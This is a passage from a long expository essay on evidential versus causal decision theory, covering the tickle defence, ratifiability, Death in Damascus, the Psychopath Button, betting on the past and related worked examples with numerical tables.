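| Feel the urge | 350 | 315 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Don't feel it | 50 | 5 (10%) | 350 | 35 (10%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 320 (80%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

The bottom row gives the agent's original credences in the lesion, 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it abstains. Among people who feel the urge, though, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often, and the same is true among people who don't. An agent who feels the urge should therefore have credence 0.9 in the lesion whichever act it supposes. Its chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so

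V(smoke) = 10 − 820 = −810

V(abstain) = −820

For an agent who feels no urge, the value of smoking is −170 and the value of not smoking is −180. Smoking is therefore better by exactly 10 whether or not the agent feels the urge, as it was under the causal rule. Someone without the urge might enjoy smoking less, but the difference would still equal whatever smoking was worth to them.

Philosophers say that the urge *screens off* the act from the lesion, because an agent who already knows about the urge learns nothing more about the lesion from the act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the argument is called the "tickle defence" because it relies on a noticeable sensation that provides all the relevant evidence.

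The screening has to be nearly perfect, because abstaining is still better news if smoking raises the credence in the lesion by more than 0.0125. That could happen if the lesion also weakened people's resolve.

### From an urge to motives in general

Newcomb's problem involves no urge, but we could add a similar sensation, such as a tingle in the agent's little finger whenever the million is in the box. Even an evidential agent would then take both boxes. Eells thought that a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a "metatickle", always serves the same purpose.

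Eells started from the idea that the predictor must have picked up on some feature of the agent that also influences its choice. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes Eells's main assumption that this common cause leads a rational person to act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that the person believes this. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) uses a broader premise, that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and that the agent knows this.

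Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, A one of its acts, and M the claim that the million is there. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps like these:

1. If C affects the act only through T, then given T, the presence of C makes the act no more or less likely: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C).
2. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so given T, the act is no evidence about C: P(C | T and A) = P(C | T).
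3. The act was evidence about the million only because it was evidence about C. So P(M | T and A) = P(M | T).

An agent who knows T has the same credence in the million whichever act it supposes. Call it m. Its news values are

V(one box) = m × $1,000,000

V(two boxes) = m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the agent's motives are typical of one-boxers, the probability m that the opaque box contains $1 million might be 0.9, and if they are typical of two-boxers, it might be 0.1. In either case, the expected payoff is $1,000 higher for two-boxing than for one-boxing.

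If R = 0.9, Jeffrey's rule favours two boxes only if the agent's knowledge of its motives removes all but 1/800 of the evidence that its act would otherwise provide. Let g be the gap between P(M|one box) and P(M|two boxes) once the agent has taken into account everything it knows about itself. The expected value of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by g × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the rule favours two boxes only if g is below 0.001. Before any self-examination, the gap is 0.8, which is 800 times that threshold.

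An evidential theorist who relies on this defence also has to give up the argument from wealth.

### Agents who can't see their own motives

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a theory of choice should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence what they do, or they may not be able to tell how strong a desire is until they act on it.

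In the table of smokers, seven eighths of smokers have the urge and one eighth of abstainers do. If an agent can't tell whether it has the urge, its credence that it has the lesion is 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.8 given that it smokes, and 0.2 given that it abstains. Smoking is again evidence of the lesion, so the evidential agent abstains.

Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is demanding too, since it requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. He thinks we should judge which theory is the better guide by comparing the best version of each, applied by someone able to use it. He adds that an agent can have access to its beliefs and desires without being able to put them into words.

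The two demands don't seem equally serious. A causal agent who is unsure what causes what can average over the possibilities, as Stalnaker's smoker did, using credences that stay the same whichever act it supposes. An evidential agent who is unsure of its motives can also average over them, but its credences about them shift with the act it supposes, which brings back the correlation the defence was meant to remove. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) quotes a passage in which Eells himself calls it desirable for a theory of choice to apply to less sophisticated agents.

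Horwich raised a different difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that an agent might know its beliefs and desires, and know that its choice results from them, without knowing *how* they produce it. It might doubt, for example, that it chooses by maximising expected utility. Its choice would then reveal something about how it makes decisions, and the predictor may have examined that process.

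Eells had tried to rule this out by assuming that the common cause has a negligible effect on whether the agent decides rationally, because upbringing and genetic make-up matter far more. This assumption is hard to accept in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers may want money equally and have the same beliefs about the set-up. If so, they differ in how they get from those beliefs and desires to a choice, and a predictor who can tell them apart must have information about that.

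### Deliberating in stages

Eells responded to Horwich's objection in 1984 with a dynamic version of the defence, in which the agent learns about itself by deliberating. The agent works out the news value of each act and begins to lean towards the one with the higher value. It then treats this leaning as further evidence, recalculates, and continues until nothing changes.

Brian Skyrms had already found a problem with deliberation of this kind, which Huttegger reconstructs. Let x be the agent's credence that it will end up taking both boxes. While two-boxing has the higher news value x rises, and while one-boxing does it falls. Eells and Jeffrey both expected an act to lose its evidential force as the agent became certain what it would do. To illustrate, let the gap be

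g = 3.2 × x × (1 − x)

which is 0.8 for an agent who is evenly divided and zero for one who is certain. An evenly divided agent sees that one-boxing is much better news, so x falls. It keeps falling until g reaches 0.001, which happens when x is about 0.0003. The two acts are now equally good news. If x fell any further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. The agent is stuck, 99.97% sure that it will take one box, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. It settles on two boxes only if it was more than 99.97% sure of doing so from the start.

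Eells replied that agents also feel some urgency to reach a decision, which pushes them out of such states. Huttegger objects that an agent's impatience isn't part of its preferences about the outcomes, so Eells was really proposing a new theory of choice. It is also unclear why impatience should push someone towards taking two boxes instead of one.

Huttegger's own solution drops the assumption that the gap closes only as the agent approaches certainty. The agent still leans towards whichever act is currently better news, but in a separate process, the gap shrinks as the agent learns more about its own inclinations, even if it remains undecided. Huttegger doesn't specify how fast the gap shrinks. Suppose each round of reflection halves it.

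| Rounds of reflection | Gap between P(M\|one box) and P(M\|two boxes) | One-boxing's lead in news value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | $799,000 |
| 5 | 0.025 | $24,000 |
| 9 | 0.0016 | $563 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | −$219 |

For nine rounds the agent leans further towards taking one box, and then it starts to lean towards taking both. Two-boxing's advantage in expected value grows towards $1,000, and the agent eventually becomes certain that it will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that this happens whatever the agent's initial leaning and however fast the gap closes, as long as it does close. The agent's final opinion about the million depends on the version of the model. In one version it ends up thinking the million is equally likely to be there or not, and in another it becomes certain that the box is empty.

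Skyrms's agent stops deliberating when the two acts are tied. Huttegger sees no reason for it to stop there, because its act would still be evidence about what is in the box, so it could still learn something by thinking about its motives.

### When the predictor knows more than the agent

Huttegger's result depends on reflection revealing to the agent everything that the predictor used. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Reflection will then only partly close the gap between the probability of the $1 million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing. If the gap shrank from 0.8 to 0.1, the expected value of one-boxing would still be $99,000 higher, and an evidential agent would take one box.

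Huttegger doesn't think it's irrational for an agent to suspect hidden influences on its choice, but he finds such an agent's position peculiar. An agent acts with "integrity", in his sense, if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and the decision rule it accepts as correct. An agent who suspects hidden influences doesn't expect to act with integrity, and regards its own choice partly as an observer would, as a clue to what is going on inside it. He argues that evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem only for such agents.

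Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, made a more sweeping claim than Huttegger does. He held that a present choice is never evidence about the past for the person making it, though it may be for other people or for the same person later. If that were true, no agent could have the conditional probabilities that lead to one-boxing.

The exception he allows covers many of the cases people have in mind when they discuss Newcomb's problem. Nozick's Being measures the state of people's brains, and the agent has enormous confidence in its predictions, probably more than most people have in their own introspection. Neal's version explicitly rules out self-knowledge that would make R the wrong figure for the agent's own case. An agent that has the same credence m in the million for both acts violates that condition, because it can't also think that the predictor is 90% likely to be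 right about it whichever act it performs. So for Neal's agent, Jeffrey's rule still recommends one box.

### A problem about popcorn

Sobel thought that the defence looked better than it was because Eells had concentrated on cases in which one act dominates. If the million is equally likely given either act, two-boxing has the higher expected utility, however likely the million is. When neither act dominates, an agent can make its act uninformative and still choose badly.

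In Sobel's example, someone in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out, so they have decided not to go for any. They are also nearly sure that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, when and only when there is some left. They think they are suggestible enough that they will go if and only if this signal influences them.

Sobel describes the payoffs only as ranging from very good to very bad. Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, and staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. The person's credence in popcorn is 0.05, but it rises to 0.95 given that they go and falls to about 0.01 given that they stay. Going then has a news value of 9, and staying has a news value close to zero. On the causal rule, going is worth −9 and staying is worth −0.1.

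Deliberating in stages makes things worse for the evidential agent. As it leans towards going, it becomes more confident that there is popcorn, which makes it lean further. By the end it may be nearly sure of popcorn whichever act it supposes, so its act gives it no further evidence about whether there is any. Even by the causal rule, it should now go, given what it has come to believe. But an agent who had followed the causal rule from the start would have stayed in its seat, and Sobel thinks that is plainly the rational thing to do.

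Khan tested Huttegger's account on another kind of problem, in which no act is dominant and each looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. By Jeffrey's rule, the better act in Newcomb's problem depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities, which self-knowledge shrinks. In Khan's case it depends on their sum, which stays the same if each probability moves towards their average, as she thinks most plausible. The agent's starting point then determines where it ends up. Deliberation brings the evidential agent to the causal answer only if the two processes run at exactly the right relative speeds, a requirement that looks forced to Khan.

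### Choosing what you would still choose

Jeffrey also wanted his rule to favour two boxes, so he tried revising it. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he discussed the idea that an agent should make only *ratifiable* choices. An act is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher news value, supposing the agent has finally decided on that act. Jeffrey's slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

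The test relies on the difference between deciding on an act and performing it. An agent might decide on one box and then, by some slip, take both. Suppose that the predictor foresees decisions with 90% accuracy but not slips. The news values, conditional on each decision, are

| | Has decided on one box | Has decided on both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

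Whether the agent supposes that it has decided on one box or both, taking both looks better by $1,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing isn't. The calculation uses only conditional probabilities, without any claims about causes or what would have happened.

Jeffrey had lost confidence in the idea by the time the book came out, because of a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Bas van Fraassen suggested to him. In it, the two prisoners are alike in their slips as well as their decisions, so if something made one stay silent after deciding to confess, it would probably affect the other in the same way. Even given that a prisoner has decided to confess, staying silent would be a sign of the partner's silence, and of a much shorter sentence. Only staying silent is therefore ratifiable, although Jeffrey was sure that the prisoner should confess. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who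 foresaw slips would likewise make one-boxing ratifiable.

Sobel found the variant implausible, because the things that stop people carrying out a final decision, such as a stroke, would hardly happen to both prisoners at once. He still thought it possible, but considered the popcorn problem a more natural way to make the point. Once the person has decided to go, there is almost certainly popcorn, so going is ratifiable. If they have decided to stay but find themselves going anyway, that is evidence that the signal is influencing them and that there is popcorn. Staying is therefore not ratifiable, and under the rule the person should go to the lobby.

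The definition of ratifiability may not avoid causal terms either. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) gave an exact version, on which an act is ratifiable if it maximises *causal* expected utility, calculated with the agent's credences conditional on performing the act. To apply it, we have to say which propositions the agent can make true at will and which states it cannot influence. Skyrms notes that both steps require causal judgement.

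He also proved that deliberation can't make the two theories agree in every case. Suppose a friendly demon puts $1 in the first of two boxes if she expects the agent to choose that box, or $2 in the second if she expects the agent to choose that one. The agent is certain that her prediction is right. If the agent settles on the first box, the second is worth nothing under the causal rule, since the demon left it empty. But the second box's news value remains $2 right up to the decision. No coherent process that changes the conditional probabilities gradually can remove this difference.

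### How much of the claim survives

For an agent who acts only on motives it fully understands, Jeffrey's rule recommends taking both boxes. Newcomb's problem by itself therefore doesn't show that such an agent needs counterfactuals, or even a rule that separates what it can influence from what its act merely indicates. The popcorn problem is better evidence for that distinction, provided we agree that the person should stay in their seat. But Jeffrey's rule still recommends one box to an agent who suspects that it doesn't fully understand its motives, so a two-boxer who wants one rule for everybody needs a different rule.

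Even an agent with full self-knowledge may rely on beliefs about causes. Eells assumed that the agent accepts a hypothesis about how the common cause leads to its act, and this is why it stops treating the act as evidence of that cause. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended the evidential theory without assuming that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. They concluded that the theory's presuppositions concern rational deliberation, not the nature of causality. If they were right, the agent needs a view of how it makes decisions, but no general theory of causes.

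Sobel also objected in 1994, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even where the evidential theory gives the right recommendation, it doesn't give it for the right reasons. Huttegger's agent takes the extra thousand only because it has thought about itself for long enough. If it had stopped after nine rounds, it would have left the money behind, although it had no more power over the contents of the box then than at the tenth round.

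Huttegger makes the same complaint about causal agents. A causal agent who suspects hidden influences on its choice also takes both boxes, but without believing that its choice comes only from its beliefs and desires, so it too may choose correctly for the wrong reasons. This seems to be a problem for the agent, but less clearly for the causal rule. The rule recommends taking both boxes because the agent can't change what is in the opaque box, which is true whatever leads the agent to choose.

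## Cases in which the causal rule seems to give bad advice

A two-boxer who rejects Jeffrey's rule still has to show that the causal rule is correct. The causal rule recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but several philosophers have described other decisions in which it seems to give bad advice. One of the oldest examples comes from Gibbard and Harper's own paper.

### Death in Damascus

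A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or ride to Aleppo overnight. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago, that lists a city for each person based on very reliable predictions of where they will be. The man will die only if he is in the city listed for him.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let d be the man's credence that the book names Damascus. Then

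U(stay) = 1 − d

U(flee) = d

So he should go to whichever city he thinks the book is less likely to name. But his own plans are evidence about the book. Suppose the predictions are 90% accurate. If he becomes sure that he will stay, d rises to 0.9, and fleeing looks much better. If he becomes sure that he will flee, d falls to 0.1, and staying looks better. Whatever he decides, the causal rule gives him a reason to change his mind.

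This instability may not be much of an objection, since the man is in a bad position and Jeffrey's rule doesn't help him either. It gives each city a news value of 0.1. *Dicing with Death* (Ahmed 2014) presents a harder case for the causal rule by adding another option. The man can pay a small fee to have the city decided by a coin toss that nobody can predict. Paying seems sensible, because he then survives with probability 0.5, compared with 0.1 if he chooses for himself. But the causal rule never recommends paying, however small the fee. Either d or 1 − d must be at least 0.5, so by the causal sum one of the cities is always at least as good as the coin, and he can go there without paying the fee.

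### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) describes a man called Paul who can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He doesn't think he is a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Let pressing be worth 10 if Paul survives and −90 if he dies, and let not pressing be worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, and pressing wouldn't turn him into one, so

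U(press) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5

The causal rule tells him to press. But conditional on pressing, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95. If he learned that he had pressed, he would expect

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85

Egan thought that Paul obviously shouldn't press the button. A causal theorist can't reply that Paul would only be managing the news by refusing, because pressing it would kill him if he were a psychopath. Egan also rejected Jeffrey's rule.

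Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, drawing on Skyrms's earlier work on deliberation, replied that Paul stops deliberating too soon. When he sees that pressing has the higher U, he begins to lean towards pressing, which is evidence that he is a psychopath. He should therefore update his credence and recalculate U. Joyce argued in 2012 that an agent should act on U only after using all the freely available evidence about what its acts would cause, and Paul's inclination to press is part of that evidence.

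If s is Paul's credence that he is a psychopath, then

U(press) = 10 × (1 − s) − 90 × s = 10 − 100s

This is positive when s is below 0.1 and negative when s is above 0.1. While s is below 0.1, Paul becomes more inclined to press, which raises s. Once s is above 0.1, he becomes less inclined to press, which lowers it. His deliberation therefore settles at s = 0.1, where both acts are worth 0.

Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath, conditional on not pressing, is 0.04. His original credence of 0.05 then means that he started out about 1% confident that he would press. At the balance point he is about 6.6% confident that he will.

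Joyce concluded that Paul may then do either. Arntzenius took the balance itself to be Paul's decision, a mixture of the two acts with a small weight on pressing. On both views, the causal rule no longer requires Paul to press the button.

But the rule doesn't tell Paul not to press the button either. If he is indifferent and happens to press, he should immediately expect to die. People who share Egan's judgement think that pressing is a mistake, not one of two acceptable options. A causal theorist could reply that they are judging the case after Paul has acted, when he has more evidence than he had at the balance point. That reply is consistent, but it may not convince someone who isn't already committed to the causal rule.

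Neither act passes Jeffrey's test of ratifiability, so the test doesn't settle the case. Not pressing looks better if Paul has decided to press, but if he has decided not to press, s is 0.04 and pressing looks better by 6.

### Betting on the past

Another set of examples uses determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix what happens at every other time. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, introduce the difficulty through the case of Simone, who can bet on a claim H about the past. She wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Her credence in H is 0.99, but she knows that if H is true, the laws guarantee that she won't bet.

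Simone can't influence the past, so the causal rule values betting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But if she bets, H must be false, so she will lose $10. If she deliberated as Joyce suggests, she would end up indifferent between betting and refusing, because leaning towards the bet lowers her credence in H. Sandgren and Williamson think indifference is still the wrong answer, since betting can't do better than refusing unless a law of nature fails.

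Ahmed's version, "Betting on the Past", makes the comparison with Newcomb's problem clearer. The agent must take one of two bets, and McNamara gives them these payoffs in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Bold bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |

H is a detailed claim about the state of the world in the distant past. The laws of nature guarantee that the agent takes the cautious bet if H is true and the bold one if H is false. Suppose for simplicity that the agent is certain of this but doesn't know whether H is true.

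The bold bet is better by $9 in each column, and nothing the agent does now can affect H. With h as the agent's credence in H,

U(cautious) = h × $1 − (1 − h) × $10 = $11h − $10

U(bold) = h × $10 − (1 − h) × $1 = $11h − $1

So the causal rule recommends the bold bet whatever h is. But an agent who takes the bold bet is certain to lose $1, and one who takes the cautious bet is certain to win $1. The other two outcomes can't occur unless the laws fail. Deliberation doesn't remove the problem this time, because the bold bet stays $9 ahead as h changes.

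The sure loss comes from holding the past fixed. Suppose the agent takes the cautious bet and H is true. On the standard reading of counterfactuals, if it had taken the bold bet, a small violation of the laws just before the choice would have made it choose differently, and H would still have been true, so it would have won $10. The agent therefore gives weight to a prize it is certain it can't win.

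### Betting on the laws

We might try to avoid this problem by changing what we hold fixed. The standard reading also causes problems when the agent bets on whether the laws are true. Let L be the claim that a particular set of deterministic laws holds without exception, and suppose the agent is almost certain of L. One bet pays $1 if L is true, and the other pays $1 if L is false.

The agent should surely bet on L. But suppose it bets on L and L is true. On the standard reading, if it had bet against L, its choice would have required a violation of the laws, so L would have been false and that bet would have won too. McNamara shows that, in general, the bet against L would win whenever the bet on L would. So U is at least as high for the bet against L, and the causal rule permits an agent to bet against something it is almost certain of.

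We could instead keep the laws and let the past differ. Gallow describes an agent who is certain that the universe began in a particular state, c. One bet pays $10 if the universe began in c and nothing otherwise. The other pays $1 if it began in c and $11 otherwise. The agent should take the first bet and collect $10.

Suppose the universe would have begun differently if the agent had chosen differently. An agent who takes the first bet gets $10 and thinks the second would have paid $11. An agent who takes the second bet gets $1 and thinks the first would have paid nothing. The second bet looks better by $1 either way, so the causal rule recommends it. The rule therefore also gives bad advice when the past is allowed to vary with the choice.

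### Whether two-boxers should accept the advice

Adam Elga argued in 2022 that the conditions for the causal dominance argument hold in Betting on the Past just as they do in Newcomb's problem. He concluded that this puts some pressure on people sympathetic to causal decision theory to take the bold bet. Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory against Elga's argument, treating the laws as predictors and emphasising how an agent's credences depend on its decision.

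Sobel and Joyce instead denied that such cases are genuine decisions. Joyce argued that agents who build their own act into the states they are considering are trying to find out what they will do, not deciding what to do. This needn't mean that determinism rules out every choice. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider only whether it will rain, and leave out the laws that settle whether they take the umbrella.

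Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which the past rules out exactly one of three acts, and the agent doesn't know which.

| | Past rules out the first act | Past rules out the second act | Past rules out the third act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Second act | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Third act | $10 | $10 | $0 |

The agent has a real choice in every column, even by Joyce's standard. The first act carries a $100 prize only when the agent can't perform it, so performing it is sure to bring nothing. Performing either the second or the third act is sure to bring $10. But if the agent thinks the three columns equally likely, the causal rule values the first act at $33.33 and each of the others at $6.67, so it recommends the first. Setting such cases aside as non-decisions would leave the agent without advice, even though the first act is clearly a bad choice.

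### Changing the rule or the counterfactuals

Sandgren and Williamson keep counterfactual reasoning but argue that some true counterfactuals are irrelevant to a choice. If H is true, it may be true that Simone would win the car if she bet. But she knows that this would take a violation of the laws, so the counterfactual gives her no reason to bet.

They build this into a rule they call Selective Causal Decision Theory. For each act, the agent ignores any dependency hypothesis that, combined with the act, would certainly violate the laws. It then scales up its credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add to 1, and calculates U as before. For the bold bet, only the possibility that H is false remains, so the bet is worth −$1. For the cautious bet, only the possibility that H is true remains, so it is worth $1. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know of any outcome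 that would violate the laws, so it keeps every hypothesis and takes both boxes.

Sandgren and Williamson discuss three standards for how sure the agent must be that an outcome would violate the laws: certainty, high credence and knowledge. If the rule requires certainty, an agent with credence 0.99 should still take the bold bet, even though it will almost certainly lose money. A lower threshold avoids this result but seems arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson don't settle which standard is right.

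Their theory may also look like evidential decision theory under another name, because it gives the two bets exactly their news values. They reply that the agent ignores an outcome because it would be futile to try to bring it about, not because the act is evidence against it. The distinction seems fair, but it limits how firmly they can recommend taking two boxes. If an agent were certain that the laws themselves guaranteed a correct prediction, the only outcomes left to consider under their rule would be $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so the rule would recommend taking one.

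Gallow keeps the rule and changes the account of counterfactuals. On that account, if the agent had chosen differently, the laws would still have held, and the universe would still have begun in the same state. Under determinism, the laws and the initial state together guarantee the actual choice, so this seems contradictory. Gallow avoids the contradiction by rejecting the principle, accepted by standard accounts, that if two things would each have been the case, then anything that follows from them together would also have been the case.

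Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with equations like Sjölander's, but doesn't require the result to describe a whole possible world. In the bet on how the universe began, an agent using this method expects $10 from the first bet and $1 from the second, so it takes the first. The agent also declines to bet on a violation of the laws.

However, this doesn't seem to prevent the sure loss from the bold bet. The dominance argument for that bet requires only that H would have been the same whatever the agent chose, which Gallow's account implies.

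McNamara also keeps the counterfactual formula, but argues that what we hold fixed depends on which questions are salient in the decision. Their answers must be causally independent of the choice, and each answer must be compatible with every option. In the bet on L, the salient question is whether L is true. If we hold the answer fixed, betting on L is worth close to $1 and betting against it is worth close to zero.

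We can divide the possibilities in Betting on the Past by whether H is true or by whether L is true. The first division gives the table in which the bold bet does better in every column. The second gives this table. Here the agent is almost, but not completely, certain of L.

| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious bet | wins $1 | wins $1 | loses $10 |
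| Bold bet | loses $1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |

Neither bet dominates in this table, and the cautious bet does better in the only column the agent takes seriously. We can't hold the answers to both questions fixed, because H and L together rule out the bold bet. McNamara therefore thinks it is indeterminate what would have happened if the agent had taken the bold bet, and allows for every way of settling this. The probability of each counterfactual then equals the corresponding conditional probability, so U equals V, and the agent takes the cautious bet.

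In Newcomb's problem, McNamara holds fixed only how much money is in the opaque box, and so recommends taking both boxes. A one-boxer will ask why he doesn't also hold fixed whether the predictor is right. McNamara answers that doing so leads to backtracking counterfactuals, and that whether the prediction is right plausibly isn't causally independent of the choice. The laws, by contrast, are independent of it. So this version of the theory still requires a judgement about causes to determine which counterfactuals matter.

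Kment (2023), in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, replaces the causal and evidential rules with one that combines them. An agent should assess an act evidentially on the assumption that facts it can't affect determine what it does, and causally on the assumption that they don't. The act's overall value is a weighted average of the two assessments, with weights that depend on the agent's beliefs about whether those facts determine its action. An agent certain of determinism therefore takes the cautious bet.

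Kment says that this account gets both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's cases right. But the account may favour one-boxing for agents who give determinism even a little credence. As a rough check, suppose that the weight on the evidential assessment equals the agent's credence in determinism, and that R = 0.9. One-boxing is ahead by $799,000 on the evidential assessment and behind by $1,000 on the causal one, so it wins overall if that credence is above 1/800. If the weights work roughly like this, a two-boxer who uses this account has to be almost sure that the past and the laws leave the choice open.

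### Newcomb insurance

The causal rule's advice at one time can also conflict with its advice at another. In his 2014 book, Ahmed described a two-stage game called "Newcomb insurance". The first stage resembles Newcomb's problem, except that the opaque box contains $100 or nothing and the transparent box is empty. In the second stage, before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

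Neal sets out the total payoffs as follows.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the agent could choose a whole plan at the start, the causal rule would exclude both plans that end with a bet on "right". Taking one box and betting "right" is always $50 worse than taking both and betting "wrong". Taking both and betting "right" is always $50 worse than taking one and betting "wrong".

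Now suppose R = 0.8 and the agent has already chosen its boxes. Betting "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and betting "wrong" is worth −$5. So a causal agent bets "right" whatever it did in the first stage, and follows a plan that its own rule excluded.

Ahmed used the game to defend one-boxers against the complaint that they could have done better by taking both boxes. Jeffrey's rule also leads to a dominated plan here, since taking one box and betting "right" has the highest news value, $85. Ahmed argued that the complaint also applies to causal agents, so it can't show that their theory is better.

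Neal replies that nobody could set up this game by ordinary means. If the agent's credence that the predictor expected one-boxing is p, then taking both boxes and betting "wrong" is worth $200p − $25, while taking one and betting "wrong" is worth $75. The first plan is better if p is above 0.5. But p falls as the agent leans towards taking both boxes, which makes the second plan more attractive, and rises again as the agent leans towards taking one.

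Neal imagines a display with a button that switches the agent's provisional choice between one box and two. The display becomes final at a moment the agent can't foresee. A causal agent who is comparing plans will keep pressing the button, so its final choice depends on the exact timing of the presses, which distracting thoughts or an uncomfortable chair could change. No predictor who relies on general facts about the agent could be right much more than half the time, but the game requires R to be above 0.75.

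Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts could predict such a choice. In that case, the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and if it is the simulation, its choice causes the prediction. Neal calculates that the causal rule would then favour taking one box and betting "right", which is worth nearly $125. Jeffrey's rule gives the same advice.

The reply is convincing for agents who choose between whole plans, but less so for agents who look ahead. An agent who foresees that it will bet "right" should take one box if p is above 0.5 and both if it is below. Leaning towards either option now makes that option look even better, so the agent doesn't keep changing its mind, and a predictor might be able to foresee its choice. It still ends up $50 worse off than it would under another plan. Neal acknowledges that this way of choosing seems stable,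 but doubts that the agent's first impression of p should determine its choice.

### Extracting money from causal agents

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler way to make causal agents lose money. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

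The seller must have filled at least one box, because the buyer can't take both. So the buyer's credences that the first box is full and that the second box is full add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a U of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The causal rule therefore tells the agent to buy. But the box that a buyer chooses is full only when the seller has made a mistake, which happens a quarter of the time. On average the buyer gets

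0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

and the seller makes a profit.

Deliberating to a balance point doesn't help here, although it did with the Psychopath Button. As the buyer leans towards one box, the other becomes more attractive, but at least one of them always looks better than keeping the money. A causal theorist can point out that some purchase would always have been better than buying nothing. If the seller expected the buyer to decline, for example, both boxes contain $3. The same kind of reasoning supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but here it doesn't tell the buyer which box to buy.

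A second version makes the loss certain. The day before the sale, having already made her prediction, the seller offers to let the buyer withdraw for $0.20. The buyer knows that it will follow the causal rule the next day, buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. So under the causal rule it should pay the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by declining both offers.

The seller profits only if she is right more than two thirds of the time. A buyer who picked a box with an unpredictable coin toss would profit by at least $0.50 on average. Neal's point about unstable choices therefore matters here too, because a causal buyer who keeps switching between the boxes might be just as hard to predict as the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument works only if the buyer's choice remains predictable despite this switching. Some causal agents might meet that condition, since they might simply stop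 deliberating after the first or second switch.

### Taking both boxes without the causal rule

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argue in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019) that two-boxing is rational, but that the usual argument for it relies on a false principle of causal dominance. In their example, an agent can take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrator divides $100 between the two boxes. If she expects the agent to take one box, she puts all the money in the other. If she expects the agent to take the envelope, she puts $50 in each box.

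The two boxes contain $100 between them, so at least one always has a causal expected value of $50 or more. The causal rule therefore never recommends the envelope, which contains $40. But people who choose a box usually get nothing, and Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope.

Their argument for two-boxing starts from actual value, roughly the good that an act would in fact bring, which also featured in Bacon's argument. An agent should choose the act with the highest actual value if that value can guide the agent's choice. This requires the agent to have what they call *stable access* to actual value. As Neal reports their definition, the agent must be in a position to know which option maximises actual value, and must still be in a position to know this conditional on choosing that option.

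In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that taking both boxes has an actual value $1,000 higher than taking one, and it would still know this if it took both. This gives it stable access, so it should take both. With the Frustrator, the agent might come to believe that box A contains the money. But conditional on choosing box A, it should expect the money to be in box B. Actual value therefore can't guide its choice, and it needs another way to choose.

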